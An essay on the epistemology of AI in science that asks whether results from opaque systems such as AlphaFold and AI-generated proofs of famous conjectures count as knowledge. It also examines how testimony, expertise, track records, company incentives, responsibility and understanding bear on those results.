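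**Knowledge can be strongly opaque.** Zakharova herself chooses this option. She draws on the philosopher Alexander Bird, who holds that scientific knowledge belongs to science as a whole and depends on its function there. For Bird, something is scientific knowledge if it can be stated as a claim, has passed procedures that tend to filter out errors, and feeds into further research or decisions. A reviewed paper in a library can be knowledge even if nobody currently remembers what it says. Zakharova goes further and argues that something can be knowledge even if no human is able to read it.

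AlphaFold's predictions meet Bird's conditions fairly well, but its hidden principle does not. Nobody can state it, reviewers can't examine it, and researchers can use it only through the predictions. Zakharova calls the distinction between using the principle directly and using it through predictions thin, since it drives the research either way. She assumes that the network contains a principle of folding and leaves open whether that principle resembles what happens in nature. But the network may not contain one at all. The tests on RfaH and on ruined binding sites suggest that AlphaFold sometimes reproduces familiar structures where a principle of folding would have given a different answer.

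**A reliabilist would say that an untested prediction can be knowledge without a known theory behind it.** Zakharova objects that knowing the odds isn't the same as knowing the result. Someone who holds one of a million lottery tickets can be almost certain of losing, but doesn't *know* that the ticket will lose. Likewise, doctors know that paracetamol usually brings down a fever, but not that it will do so for a particular patient. She also imagines a guru with an excellent record of predicting Nobel-worthy discoveries, and thinks it absurd to count the guru's next prediction as scientific knowledge.

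The lottery comparison is weaker than it looks, because AlphaFold's prediction depends on the protein. Given a sequence that folds into a different shape, it will usually predict a different shape. In the same way, a person who sees a dog would usually not have seen one if the room had been empty. A ticket holder, however, would expect to lose even with the winning ticket, because the odds don't depend on which ticket wins. This difference explains why people can know from sight that a dog is in the room but can't know from the odds that a ticket will lose.

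The same comparison shows when a good track record is not enough. When Masters and colleagues ruined a protein's binding site, AlphaFold 3 often still predicted that the molecule would be there. In such cases it would have made the same prediction whether or not it was true, so the user is in much the same position as the ticket holder. A biologist can therefore reasonably claim to know the overall fold of an ordinary protein from a confident prediction, but not how a mutation changes it.

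Zakharova also doubts that computational reliabilism can apply to AlphaFold, because nobody can validate its predictions for proteins whose structures are unknown. But CASP's blind tests validate such predictions every two years. No test can cover every protein in the database, just as no one has tested aspirin on every patient. The tests can show which kinds of protein AlphaFold predicts accurately, and they have already found several kinds that it doesn't.

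## Is relying on an AI system like relying on a human expert?

Even when people rely on a track record, they usually learn about it from other people. A biologist who looks up a structure in the AlphaFold Database, for example, can take the CASP assessors' word that AlphaFold is accurate without studying the results herself. The assessors in turn relied on the laboratories that measured the structures.

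In *Epistemic Dependence* (1985), the philosopher John Hardwig argues that people rely on others' evidence for most of what they know. He believed that smoking causes lung cancer and that his car kept stalling because of its carburettor, but he had no evidence of his own for either. He could imagine gathering the evidence for any one of his beliefs, but not for all of them.

Suppose a doctor has good evidence that a patient's irregular heartbeat is harmless. The patient doesn't have that evidence, but he may have good reasons to believe that the doctor has it. Hardwig thinks those reasons make it rational for the patient to believe his heartbeat is harmless, even if he couldn't carry out the tests, judge how well the doctor did them or understand the results. Hardwig also thinks that a rational layperson should sometimes refuse to think for himself, because someone who insisted on working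 everything out alone would end up with crude and untested beliefs.

Scientists depend on one another in the same way. *Instruments, agents, and artificial intelligence* (Duede, 2022) describes a physicist who uses a theorem but can't follow its proof. She knows the mathematician who proved it is well regarded and other mathematicians have reviewed the proof. These are reasons to believe a good proof exists, but they aren't part of the proof itself.

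Hardwig concludes that such second-hand reasons are not evidence for the claim itself, because the medical case for the diagnosis is no stronger after the patient hears about it. Almassi, in *Experts, Evidence, and Epistemic Independence*, accepts Hardwig's point about dependence but rejects this conclusion. Almassi seems right, because hearing the diagnosis gives the patient more reason to expect good health, as evidence normally would.

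Hardwig adds that a chain of people relying on one another must end with someone who has the evidence. The number theorist Dongryul Kim told the Financial Times that OpenAI's October proof of a special case of the Hodge conjecture, another of the Clay Institute's prize problems, had spared him some technical difficulties. But he did not know whether anyone understood the proof, and 72news.ru's *FT* (2026), a Russian summary of the interview, describes it as unverified. If nobody has checked the proof, anyone who relies on it through Kim's work is relying on a chain that ends with a language model.

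The philosopher Tyler Burge argued in 1998 that people can accept a computer's part in a proof much as they accept testimony. He thinks we are entitled to believe what others tell us unless we have reason to doubt it, because an intelligible statement is normally a sign of a rational source, and rational sources tend to aim at the truth. A computer's report that a calculation succeeded is intelligible too, and rational people designed the machine that produced it. On this view, a mathematician can accept the computer's part of the four-colour proof as she would accept a colleague's lemma, without first collecting the evidence about the machine that Tymoczko thought she needed.

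Burge's argument suits a program that carries out known mathematical steps. It is much weaker for a language model, because developers train these models to produce intelligible text, and a model's wrong answers are usually as intelligible as its right ones.

### Does somebody have to understand the system?

Inkeri Koskinen, a philosopher of science at the University of Helsinki, argues in *We Have No Satisfactory Social Epistemology of AI-Based Science* (2023) that opaque AI breaks the arrangement that makes it safe for scientists to depend on others' work. Scientists can't recheck everything their colleagues do, so they have to trust one another not to invent data, to follow agreed procedures and to make acceptable trade-offs. For example, a researcher classifying doubtful medical scans must weigh the risk of alarming a healthy patient against the risk of missing a cancer. Peer review and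 careful record-keeping reduce the need for trust, but they also depend on people being honest.

Trust of this kind makes sense only towards someone who can take responsibility, so it can't apply to an instrument. Koskinen thinks scientists have been able to rely on instruments by trusting the people responsible for them, just as someone who crosses a bridge trusts its engineers. A biologist doesn't need to know how her microscope works as long as somebody does and can take responsibility for it.

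If an AI system is essentially opaque, even its developers don't know how it reaches a particular answer, though they know how they trained it. Koskinen describes a small, brightly coloured patch that researchers designed in 2018 to fool image classifiers. Classifiers shown a scene containing the patch reported a toaster, whatever else was in the picture, and it is still not entirely clear why. A scientist would notice if a classifier mistook a seagull for a toaster, but might well miss a subtler error.

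Human minds are opaque too. A radiologist, for example, can't say exactly how she spotted a tumour. But Koskinen argues that scientists don't accept what goes on in someone's head as a justification. However a scientist arrives at a claim, she must offer grounds that others can examine, and a claim from an opaque network may have none.

Ortmann (2025), in *Of Opaque Oracles*, offers AlphaFold 2 as a counterexample. Biologists can reasonably rely on it even though nobody understands everything the network learned in training. Ortmann argues that they need compelling evidence that it is reliable for their intended use, and trustworthy researchers who have tested it properly. CASP's assessors can vouch for whether the test was blind and the scoring fair, even though they can't explain why AlphaFold put a helix in a particular place.

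Koskinen and Ortmann disagree less than it seems. Both accept that nobody fully understands such a network, and both think science needs trustworthy people. But Koskinen thinks those people must understand how the system reaches its results, while Ortmann thinks they need only know how well it performs on the relevant kind of case.

The history of instruments supports Ortmann's view. Duede points out that seventeenth-century astronomers could not explain how their lenses magnified, yet Galileo kept improving his telescopes. Alchemists used litmus to test for acids centuries before anyone understood the chemistry behind it. If science always needed somebody who understood the instrument, these astronomers and alchemists should not have believed their results.

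Koskinen's argument is stronger where no measurement can settle whether an answer is right. Researchers can measure a protein's shape, but if a network sorts a million online posts into hateful and harmless ones, they can compare its choices only with people's judgements, and reasonable people draw the line in different places. Somebody ought to be able to say where the line is and defend it, but nobody can if the network drew it.

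### Neither an instrument nor an expert

The telescope may still be a poor model for AI. Duede argues that the usual reasons for believing instruments and experts don't apply to *deep learning*, which uses neural networks with many layers. He accepts, though, that scientists can be justified in relying on it.

A Geiger counter contains a gas in an electric field. When radiation passes through, it knocks an electron loose from a gas atom. That electron knocks more loose, and the cascade produces a pulse that the device counts. Under the right conditions, the laws of physics make this happen every time. Once users have found the limits within which the counter works, they can rely on it even if they don't know why it works. AlphaFold is a mathematical function that someone applies to a sequence, and it has no such physical connection to the protein.

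A physical climate model, like a trained network, is just mathematics, but its programmers know which equations it solves and when their method of solving them works. Duede thinks this knowledge justifies belief in a simulation, even though nobody could follow all its calculations. No one has the same knowledge of a trained network, because no one can state the general principles it applies.

A network doesn't fit the model of an expert either. A physicist who accepts a mathematician's theorem believes that there is a proof and that other mathematicians can examine it. Even if a network had reasons for its outputs, nobody could examine them as mathematicians examine a proof. Some tools estimate how an output would change if the input were slightly different, and researchers infer from this what the network responded to. Duede objects that scientists don't learn a colleague's reasons by estimating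 how she would have answered another question.

He also doesn't think a good test record is enough by itself. Developers can train several networks that score equally well on the same test but behave differently in use, and no one can tell from the scores which will fail.

Duede thinks experiments on the networks themselves are a more promising source of justification. For example, Masters and colleagues disrupted proteins' binding sites to see whether AlphaFold 3 would still place the drug there. They learned something important about when to trust the program's predictions without learning how it makes them. Duede calls the justification from such experiments a new category, but doctors learned about aspirin in much the same way, by trying it on patients.

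### How a layperson can judge an expert

Most people who use an AI system will never run such experiments. They are like Hardwig's patient, who has to decide whether to believe a doctor. Goldman (2001), in *Experts*, suggests five things a layperson can consider: the experts' arguments, whether other experts agree, their credentials, their track records and their interests. Parliament of Australia's *Expertise and public policy* offers policy makers a similar list and says using it takes "social expertise", the everyday skill of judging whom to believe. People learned that skill by dealing with other people, and much of it doesn't carry over to AI.

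A layperson usually can't tell whether an expert's arguments are sound, but can watch how the expert responds to objections. Goldman warns that a quick, smooth reply may show only that someone is good at debating, and language models reply quickly and smoothly to almost anything. Tao told Live Science, in *'Proof by intimidation'*, that terrible mathematicians also used to write terribly, but that "AI has broken that signal". AlphaFold gives no arguments, so its users can't judge it this way, but they also can't be misled by persuasive ones.

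*Agreement* among experts, as among proof checkers, is much weaker evidence when they share blind spots. Suppose two doctors each get 80 per cent of yes-or-no diagnoses right, and the patient initially thinks both answers are equally likely. When one doctor says yes, the odds that she is right are 4 to 1. If the other examines the patient independently and also says yes, the odds rise to 16 to 1. But if he repeats whatever she says, his agreement adds nothing. Goldman similarly argues that followers who believe everything a guru tells them add no evidence to his word, however many of them there are.

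AI models trained on similar data are likely to fall in between. The table shows what happens on 100 questions when two hypothetical models are each right 80 per cent of the time, and one is also wrong on 80 per cent of the questions the other gets wrong.

| | Two independent doctors | Two similar models |
|---|---|---|
| Both right | 64 | 76 |
| Both wrong | 4 | 16 |
| They disagree | 32 | 8 |
| Chance that they are right when they agree | 94% | 83% |

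The models agree more often than the doctors, but their agreement raises the chance of a right answer only from 80 to 83 per cent. Pearl and Boltz-2, for example, both put the same coronavirus drug in the wrong pocket. Human experts share textbooks and teachers, so their errors overlap too. According to Goldman, a second opinion can be useful without being completely independent, as long as the second expert is more likely to agree if the claim is true than if it is false.

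Credentials are useful when they measure the ability that matters. Lee (2026), in *Critically Engaged Pragmatism*, warns that scientists have often taken a sign of credibility from one setting and relied on it in another where it means much less. She calls this "inference by false ascent" and considers it a particular danger with AI tools that evaluate research. For example, a medical student who passes her finals has probably also learned to notice when a patient looks ill, because people tend to acquire these abilities together, but a language model can pass the same exam without ever having seen a patient. Similarly, AlphaFold's developers won a Nobel Prize for predicting protein structures, but the prize is no reason to trust the program's predictions about the effect of a mutation.

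*Track records* are the most useful of the five for AI, and a layperson can sometimes check them. Few people can predict the next eclipse or tomorrow's weather, but anyone can see whether a prediction was right. A doctor's record covers a whole career, but developers keep replacing their models. ECMWF replaced the first version of AIFS after about 15 months, and the new version needs its own record. OpenAI's 722 mathematical manuscripts came largely from a model the company had not released, so outsiders had almost no record to go on.

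### Companies that announce their own results

Goldman's remaining test, which concerns interests, applies to the company that announces an AI system's results, since the system itself has no career to advance. Information Age's *Why OpenAI's latest results left mathematicians in shock* (2026) notes that impressive mathematics could help OpenAI before its planned stock market launch, at a reported valuation of up to $1.4 trillion. This is a reason to be careful about how the company describes its results, though it doesn't make them wrong.

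In October 2025 Kevin Weil, a manager at OpenAI, announced that GPT-5 had found solutions to ten previously unsolved Erdős problems. Thomas Bloom, who runs the public database of these problems, called this "a dramatic misinterpretation". He lists a problem as open if he doesn't know of a solution, and GPT-5 had found existing papers that he had missed. Bloom could correct the claim quickly because he knew what "open" meant in his database. According to an article reposted on SoylentNews, the researchers admitted the mistake, and most of the posts have since disappeared.

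A more recent case is harder for outsiders to judge. On 26 October 2026 OpenAI announced a proof that Yang–Mills theory, the mathematical framework behind much of particle physics, exists in a precise mathematical sense. Proving this is part of another Clay prize problem. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up* (2026) reports that the company kept the 1,147-page proof private while a committee of five physicists decided what to do with it. The committee later released the Lean code with an assessment.

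Peter Woit, a mathematical physicist at Columbia University, then argued in *The Yang-Mills Publicity Stunt* that the announcement was extremely misleading. The official description of the prize problem excludes "weak existence" proofs, which show that a series of approximations to the theory has some limit, but not that the limit has the properties the theory needs. Woit says OpenAI proved only this weaker result. He is one critic, and an angry one, but he quotes the official wording, so other specialists can check his objection. Rerunning the Lean code would not settle this, because the dispute is about whether the theorem is the one the press release described.

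Anthropic also stood to gain from Alpöge's proof of the Riemann Hypothesis. That is a reason to discount the company's word, but it matters much less in that case because people outside the company ran the checks.

### Who answers for an error?

When a doctor makes a serious mistake, we expect her to explain what went wrong, accept any blame and do better next time. With an AI system, there may be no single person who can do all of this.

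Peters (2024), in *Living with Uncertainty*, worries that Koskinen's position, that nobody can take responsibility for an opaque system, lets developers deny responsibility for its errors. Koskinen had answered that developers are morally, and sometimes legally, responsible for making a tool whose workings they can't vouch for. Peters thinks they are also responsible for whether people should believe its results. They choose the training data, run the tests and can retrain the system when it relies on the wrong things.

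Peters describes how developers can look for such faults. A tool may indicate, for example, that a network bases its diagnosis on one part of a brain scan. If the developers hide that part and the network does just as well, the tool's explanation was probably wrong. Peters admits that no single method is foolproof, but thinks that several together can give developers good grounds for vouching for a system. He compares this with a radiologist who supports a diagnosis of Alzheimer's disease by pointing to deposits in the brain, her training and her past accuracy. We trust her even though she can't describe everything that went on in her mind either. In his view, trust and responsibility come in degrees, so a developer can have a good deal of both without understanding the system completely.

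Peters is right that developers must answer for how they built and tested a system. They can do so without being able to explain a particular error. After the Ariane 5 failure, engineers could find and correct the faulty code, but nobody can trace a misplaced side chain to a few of AlphaFold's weights in the same way. AlphaFold's developers can instead train the network on more examples and test whether such errors become rarer.

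Suppose a chemist wastes a year on a drug because AlphaFold put a side chain in the wrong position with high confidence. DeepMind should answer for whether it reported the program's accuracy honestly, and the chemist for not measuring the structure before relying on such a detail. But neither can explain why the program got this side chain wrong.

In mathematics, the author is normally responsible for answering colleagues' questions and correcting mistakes. Benjamin Friedman, a postdoctoral fellow at the Université du Québec à Montréal, notes in his essay *Human skepticism and formal verification* (Proofs and Prompts, 2026) that OpenAI's manuscripts all list their author simply as "OpenAI". The mathematicians who worked on them are anonymous, so a reader who finds a gap in an argument has no named person to ask.

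### Is accepting a Lean proof an appeal to authority?

Friedman's main concern is how readers should judge the manuscripts that came with Lean code. He believes results that have passed Lean's checks, but says that believing them on this basis is basically an appeal to authority. He follows René Descartes, who resolved to accept nothing until he was entirely convinced of it. By that standard, Friedman doesn't know that any given OpenAI theorem is true until he has studied it and convinced himself.

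Friedman describes a proof as a dialogue between a prover and a sceptic, an idea he takes from the philosopher Catarina Dutilh Novaes. The sceptic believes only what the prover forces her to accept. Lean does part of the sceptic's job mechanically, but Friedman thinks its certificate is a poor substitute for a person's own doubts. He borrows an example from the mathematician David Bessis: if you try to imagine a straight line that crosses a circle at three points, you fail, and the failure convinces you that two is the most there can be. Someone who only reads that Lean has accepted the theorem doesn't have that experience.

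Whether it is an appeal to authority depends on what the believer has done. A mathematician who downloads Alpöge's files and runs a checker on them doesn't have to take anyone's word for the outcome, although she still relies on the software and her computer. Most people have only read that Sutherland and others did this, so they are appealing to authority in the way Hardwig describes. But they have an advantage over Hardwig's patient, who relies on a doctor's judgement that another doctor may not share. Anyone with a suitable computer can repeat the check, so a false report would soon be discovered.

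Friedman's standard is also too strict as an account of knowledge. Under it, a number theorist who uses Fermat's Last Theorem without having worked through Wiles's proof doesn't know that the theorem is true, and mathematicians don't know most of the results they cite from outside their specialities. Hardwig's account allows them to know these things. Friedman is more convincing when he recommends scepticism as a habit, because mathematicians develop their intuition by trying to refute claims and finding out why they can't, and accepting a certificate gives them no practice at this.

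## What is missing when a result is right but nobody understands it?

If Lean's checkers passed a proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, a mathematician who accepted the result on that basis would know that it is true but not why. Even someone who is told the reason may not understand it. Suppose an investigator tells a family that faulty wiring burned down their house. Their four-year-old can repeat this, and in a sense she knows why the house burned down, but she has no idea how wiring could start a fire. The philosopher Duncan Pritchard uses a case like this to argue that understanding takes more than knowing the cause.

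The child's parents can answer questions that the investigator never addressed, such as whether the fire would have started with the power off. Another philosopher, James Woodward, calls these "what-if-things-had-been-different" questions and holds that a good explanation lets people answer them.

Mathematical explanations do this too. The Lean proof that the first *n* odd numbers add up to *n*² only confirms a formula somebody has already guessed. The picture of L-shaped borders around a growing square shows where the formula comes from, and anyone who grasps it can work out a formula for even numbers. A border of 4 tiles turns a rectangle of 1 by 2 tiles into one of 2 by 3, and a border of 6 makes it 3 by 4, so the first *n* even numbers add up to *n*(*n* + 1). The idea also works in three dimensions. Adding 7 blocks to a single block makes a cube two blocks wide, and adding 19 more makes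 one three blocks wide, so 1 + 7 + 19 = 3³.

Kevin Buzzard told Fortune (2026) that people understand a result once they can hold it in their heads and work it out again from the main idea. Philosophers disagree about what this understanding is. Alison Hills argues that it is a special ability, while Stephen Grimm's view is closer to saying that it is just more knowledge of what depends on what. Both views give us reason to test people with new questions, since they may have memorised the answers to old ones.

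### Does opacity rule out understanding?

The philosopher Emily Sullivan argues in *Understanding from Machine Learning Models* (2022) that people can gain understanding from a model even if they can't follow its workings. One of her examples is the economist Thomas Schelling's model of segregation, in which households on a checkerboard move if too few of their neighbours are like them. The households usually end up in separate blocks, even when every one of them would be content to live in a mixed area. A user needs to know the rule for moving, but not how the programmer coded it. The model shows one way segregation could arise, but whether it explains a real city depends on why people there moved, which can't be learned from the code.

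Sullivan calls a lack of such evidence *link uncertainty* and thinks that this, rather than opacity, is the main obstacle to understanding the world through neural networks. Doctors have long known that a mole's appearance is related to whether it is cancerous, so a network that classifies photographs of moles has a well-supported link to the disease. In 2018 two researchers claimed that a network could tell people's sexual orientation from dating-site photographs. They suggested that hormones in the womb affect both faces and orientation, but the network could instead have used grooming or poses. Sullivan considers the link far too uncertain for the network to explain anything.

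Tim Räz and Claus Beisbart reply that her argument works only for a weak kind of understanding. They argue that to explain a phenomenon with a network, people also need to understand the network. Mole classification partly supports them. Some of the researchers behind one classifier later noticed that it was more likely to classify a mole as cancerous if the photograph included a ruler, probably because doctors tend to measure the moles that worry them. The link between appearance and cancer was well established, but the network was partly relying on the ruler.

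To discover this, the researchers had to find out what the network was responding to, though they didn't have to trace millions of weights. Some opacity therefore matters. Sullivan's argument allows for this, since she accepts that a model nobody understands even in outline can't explain much.

### Feeling that one understands

People are poor judges of their own understanding. In 2002 the psychologists Leonid Rozenblit and Frank Keil asked people how well they understood everyday devices such as zips and flush toilets. Their ratings fell after they tried to write out how the devices work. In a later study, Steven Sloman and Nathaniel Rabb described made-up natural phenomena to participants, who rated their own understanding higher if they read that scientists had explained the phenomenon, even without reading the explanation.

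The anthropologist Lisa Messeri and the psychologist Molly Crockett draw on this research in *Artificial intelligence and illusions of understanding in scientific research* (2024). They warn that AI could lead scientists to produce more while understanding less, and distinguish three illusions. In the *illusion of explanatory depth*, scientists mistake a tool's accurate predictions for their own understanding. For example, a biologist looking at AlphaFold's predicted structure of a protein may feel she knows how the protein folds.

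Scientists under the *illusion of exploratory breadth* believe they are considering every plausible hypothesis when they are considering only those that AI tools can test. For example, some psychologists have proposed using language models in place of human volunteers. They could ask a model about anything that can be put into words, but they could not use it to study how people move or react to a loud noise. They might also fall for the *illusion of objectivity*, treating the model as having no point of view or as representing everyone's, when its answers depend on whose writing its developers trained it on.

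There is some evidence of narrowing. Qianyue Hao, Fengli Xu, Yong Li and James Evans examined 41.3 million research papers and reported in 2026 that scientists who use AI publish about three times as many papers as those who don't, but that AI-assisted research covers a nearly 5 per cent smaller range of topics. The comparison can't show that AI caused the difference, because scientists may adopt AI mainly in fields that already have plenty of data. It also doesn't show that they are under an illusion, since they may know that they have chosen a narrower topic.

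These illusions can all arise without AI. Scientists can run a statistical test without understanding it, and every method makes some questions easier to study than others. Messeri and Crockett argue that AI is a particular concern because people see it as superhuman and impartial, which discourages them from looking for what it leaves out. Mario Krenn and colleagues had been more hopeful in 2022. They described AI as a kind of microscope and a source of ideas, and suggested that it might one day understand things itself and teach them to people. They proposed testing this by having a student learn from the machine and then questioning the student. Such a test would also expose an illusion of explanatory depth.

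### A proof its author could not explain

When Alpöge released his proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, he said that he could not yet explain all of it. The hypothesis implies that the error in a standard formula for counting the primes below a limit never grows much faster than the square root of that limit. For a limit of one million, the square root is 1,000, and the formula overestimates the actual count of 78,498 primes by only about 130. Nearly everyone already believed the hypothesis, and many mathematicians had wanted an explanation more than confirmation. "We really wanted to know why it was true," the Oxford mathematician James Maynard said, as Hindustan Times reports.

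Scientific American's *The million-dollar math problem hardly anyone is trying to solve* reports that mathematicians in a conversation at a 2024 Harvard workshop agreed it didn't matter whether a person or a computer solved their favourite problem, as long as they could read the proof. According to International Business Times' *Anthropic Mathematician Claims Claude Helped Prove Riemann Hypothesis*, Héctor Pasten of the Pontifical Catholic University of Chile compared a correct and understood proof of the Riemann hypothesis to a Rosetta Stone. He thought it would complete a dictionary between branches of mathematics whose connections are only partly known.

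Some mathematicians therefore objected to how Alpöge released his proof. Brian Conrad, of Stanford University, called it "frankly completely outrageous" for Alpöge to publish a proof he did not fully understand. The Algorithmic Bridge quotes two others. Andrew Granville, of the Université de Montréal, thought Alpöge should have prepared an intelligible account before announcing the result. Maksym Radziwiłł, of New York University, said that mathematics is about the question "why?" and that the proof "doesn't answer it at all".

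Frank Calegari, of the University of Chicago, tells his students that understanding is the goal, but he defended the release. He compared Alpöge to someone who finds the volume with the proof in a library of every possible book and takes it off the shelf. On this view, Alpöge did not claim to have written the book in the usual sense, and mathematicians could now start studying it.

Calegari has the better argument about whether to publish. If Alpöge had waited until he understood everything, other mathematicians would have gone months without the proof and could not have helped to explain it. The critics have a stronger point about the division of labour. Alpöge announced the famous result and left others to make sense of code that, by his own account, "is full of garbage". If mathematicians give most of the credit to such announcements, fewer people will have a reason to write the explanations.

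On the same day, a draft proof by another mathematician, Alessandro Masullo, became public. He had worked on it for almost twelve years without AI. In a news report reproduced in Off the Kuff's *Has the Riemann Hypothesis been solved?*, he says it is not yet fit for submission. Conrad, who supervised his doctorate, considers it credible and without major gaps. The draft is more than 900 pages long, but Masullo knows what each part is for. Alpöge's proof is the one to rely on for certainty that the hypothesis is true, but readers might learn more about why it is true from Masullo's, if it turns out to be right.

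### The Leiden Declaration

Several months earlier, mathematicians had set out what they expect from proofs in the *Leiden Declaration on Artificial Intelligence and Mathematics* (Alper, Barany, Chavarri Villarello and colleagues, 2026). It grew out of a conference at Leiden University, and the International Mathematical Union has endorsed it. According to the declaration, people regard proofs as giving the highest degree of certainty and "imparting understanding of why their conclusions are true". It also counts mathematicians' own understanding and judgement among the products of mathematics, and warns that automation could cause some of this to be lost permanently.

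The declaration recommends that professional organisations set standards for machine proofs, rather than asking mathematicians to reject them. These standards might include formal verification and "human descriptions of central arguments". It also says that press releases and blog posts cannot replace peer review. Alpöge's release was formally verified, but he had no full human description to offer and published on his own website. The declaration places such duties mostly on authors and organisations, but it doesn't say how long an author may take to supply a description or whether other people may write it.

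### Turning the code into mathematics

WIRED Japan's *AIが数学界屈指の難問「リーマン予想」を証明。人間はその解読に苦闘している* reports that Alpöge's figure of 250,000 pages was a joke. Forshaw (2026) still gave it as fact on 4 December in *What does AI’s proof of the Riemann hypothesis mean for mathematics?* The code's length is a more reliable measure, but much of the code is unnecessary.

Alpöge's announcement, in a passage quoted in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (Mowshowitz, 2026), hints at the idea behind the proof. It traces the argument to a method that Sergei Stepanov used on an easier version of the problem, with polynomials in place of whole numbers. Stepanov's method puts an upper limit on the number of solutions to an equation by constructing a polynomial that has a repeated zero at every solution. A polynomial of degree 1,000 has at most 1,000 zeros, counting repeats, so if it has a tenfold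 zero at every solution, there can be at most 100 solutions.

Mathematicians detect a polynomial's repeated zeros by differentiating it, but there is no obvious way to differentiate a whole number. Alpöge and Claude got around this by chaining together *theta lifts*, which turn one highly symmetric function into another. Each lift imitates one repetition of a zero. For a sum over the numbers up to *X*, Claude suggested a chain of √*X* lifts, which is 1,000 lifts when *X* is a million. Alpöge thought this line alone would make fellow mathematicians "fall out of their chairs".

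Michael Rubinstein, of the University of Waterloo, has published an analysis that explains the central argument in 15 steps, according to Root.cz's *Důkaz Riemannovy hypotézy zkrácen o 99,6 %*. It connects the distribution of the primes to elliptic curves and theta functions. One of the main ideas is to construct objects that are highly divisible but can't be very large. Among ordinary whole numbers, for example, a number divisible by 1,000 is either 0 or at least 1,000 in size, so proving that it is smaller than 1,000 proves that it is 0. Divisibility seems to serve the same purpose here as repeated zeros do in Stepanov's method.

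Luke Sernau and colleagues at Anthropic used Claude to cut the proof to 76,000 lines of code. They also released a version of about 300,000 lines that is meant to be more readable, so the shortest version is apparently not the easiest to follow. Bartosz Naskręcki, who co-wrote the Leiden Declaration, has prepared a written account of 1,155 pages, and a separate project has published one of 1,687 pages. Abhishek Saha, of Queen Mary University of London, told WIRED that mathematicians working together could produce a readable version of under 10,000 pages, and possibly under 1,000.

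AI did much of the work on both long accounts, and nobody has independently reviewed either in full. A written argument can differ from the Lean code that supposedly matches it, as happened with the two versions of OpenAI's Navier–Stokes proof. A reader could therefore follow a fluent chapter, feel that she understands the proof, and be mistaken about how it works, which is the danger that Messeri and Crockett describe.

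It is also too early to say how much new mathematics the proof contains. According to Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem*, Tao said in March 2026 that solving the problem would probably take a new type of mathematics or a new connection between existing areas. The connections Rubinstein describes could be an example of the latter. Alpöge expects most of the argument to turn out to be unnecessary once someone finds a simpler proof.

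On 29 November the company Axiom Math announced a formal proof that extends the method to the zeta functions of certain other number systems. The proof takes three published theorems as axioms, and people still have to check that the code states those theorems correctly. If the proof holds up, the method will have been useful before any full account of it has passed independent review. That would count against the idea that a result is useless until people understand it, though Axiom's team may have understood the parts it needed.

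### What people have learned from machines

The knot-theory study of 2021, by Alex Davies and colleagues, is a clearer case of a machine result that led to human understanding. Guided by their network, the mathematicians proved how closely a knot's signature, σ, must follow its natural slope, the quantity they had built from its geometry:

|2σ − slope| ≤ *c* × volume / *r*³

Here *c* is a constant, and the volume is that of the space around the knot, measured in a particular curved geometry. The number *r*, the injectivity radius, is small when that space contains very short loops. Unlike the network, the formula therefore shows what would happen if the loops got shorter: *r* would fall and the limit on the difference would become looser, so the slope might be a poor guide to the signature. The mathematicians also found a sharper version that corrects for short loops linked with the knot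 an odd number of times, and they applied their results to other knot problems.

The computer scientist Ernest Davis objected that an ordinary statistical analysis would probably have found the same pattern. He may be right. Similarly, a simple formula later matched the aftershock network. Whether or not he is right, the understanding came from people who worked out when the pattern fails and why.

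Chess offers a more direct test of whether people can learn from a machine that is better than any of them. Lisa Schut and colleagues (2025) tried to extract ideas from AlphaZero, a DeepMind program that learned chess by playing against itself. As AlphaZero considers a position, its network represents the board as a long list of numbers. The researchers compared the line of play that AlphaZero preferred with one that it rejected. They looked for a pattern of weights, *v*, for which

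*v* · *z*(preferred) ≥ *v* · *z*(rejected)

at each step, where *z* is the list of numbers and the dot means multiplying matching entries and adding up the results. Such a pattern might represent an idea that makes one plan better than another. They favoured patterns that use few of the numbers, since these are more likely to stand for a single idea.

Many of the candidate ideas would have been useless or already familiar to chess players. To test whether an idea could be taught, the researchers trained a weaker version of AlphaZero on positions that illustrate it, then checked whether it chose better moves in other positions of the same kind. To test whether an idea was new, they checked whether patterns from AlphaZero's games could reproduce it better than patterns from human games.

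Four grandmasters then tried to solve puzzles based on the surviving ideas, studied the moves AlphaZero would have played, and tried a new set of puzzles. All four did better on the second set. They were given examples, not verbal explanations, so the study is evidence that they could apply something new, but not that they could say what it was. The study also had only four players and no comparison group that practised without seeing AlphaZero's moves, so some of the improvement could have come from getting used to the puzzles.

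Biologists would like to learn from protein models in a similar way. Elana Simon and James Zou (2025) examined ESM-2, a network that learned about proteins by predicting hidden amino acids in their sequences. Because a single unit in such a network often responds to several unrelated things, they trained a *sparse autoencoder*, a second network that rewrites the first one's internal numbers in terms of a large set of features, only a few of which are active at a time. They then compared these features with biologists' labels for parts of proteins, such as binding sites.

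Researchers found up to 2,548 features in a single layer of ESM-2 that matched known biological concepts, covering up to 143 concepts in all. The network's individual units had at most 46 clear matches in a layer. One feature also responded to a known motif in a protein whose database entry did not list it, and a second database confirmed that the motif was there.

A match does not show that the network uses a feature to make its predictions. In 2025, Nithin Parsan, David Yang and John Yang tested more directly whether features affect predictions, using ESMFold, a structure predictor built on ESM-2. By changing selected features inside the network, they made it predict structures with more of their surface exposed to water, although the protein's sequence stayed the same.

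So far, this research has mostly recovered what biologists already knew. This is a sensible first test because the researchers can tell whether they have labelled a feature correctly. A feature that matches nothing familiar could be a discovery or a quirk of the training data, and researchers would have to experiment on real proteins to find out which. Nobody has yet extracted a general account of how proteins fold.

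### When understanding prevents mistakes

The Riemann Hypothesis is still unproven. If an AI proved it and several programs checked every step, understanding why it is true would add little to mathematicians' confidence in it. That understanding would help them simplify the proof, teach it and extend it. These are good reasons to want an explanation, but mathematicians wouldn't need one to accept the theorem.

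People need understanding more as a safeguard when they have no formal proof to check. In 2012 Shinichi Mochizuki released a proof of more than 500 pages of the abc conjecture, a problem about whole numbers. Almost nobody could follow it. Quanta Magazine's *Why Mathematical Proof Is a Social Compact* (2023) recounts how two mathematicians eventually translated large parts of it into more familiar terms and reported a "serious, unfixable gap". Mochizuki replied that they had not understood his work. Without a formal proof, other mathematicians had to decide who was right by trying to understand the argument themselves.

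A sense of understanding can also hide an error. In 1879 Alfred Kempe published a short proof of the four-colour theorem that people could follow. Mathematicians accepted it for eleven years, until Percy Heawood found a map on which its method fails. A proof checker would have rejected Kempe's argument at once.

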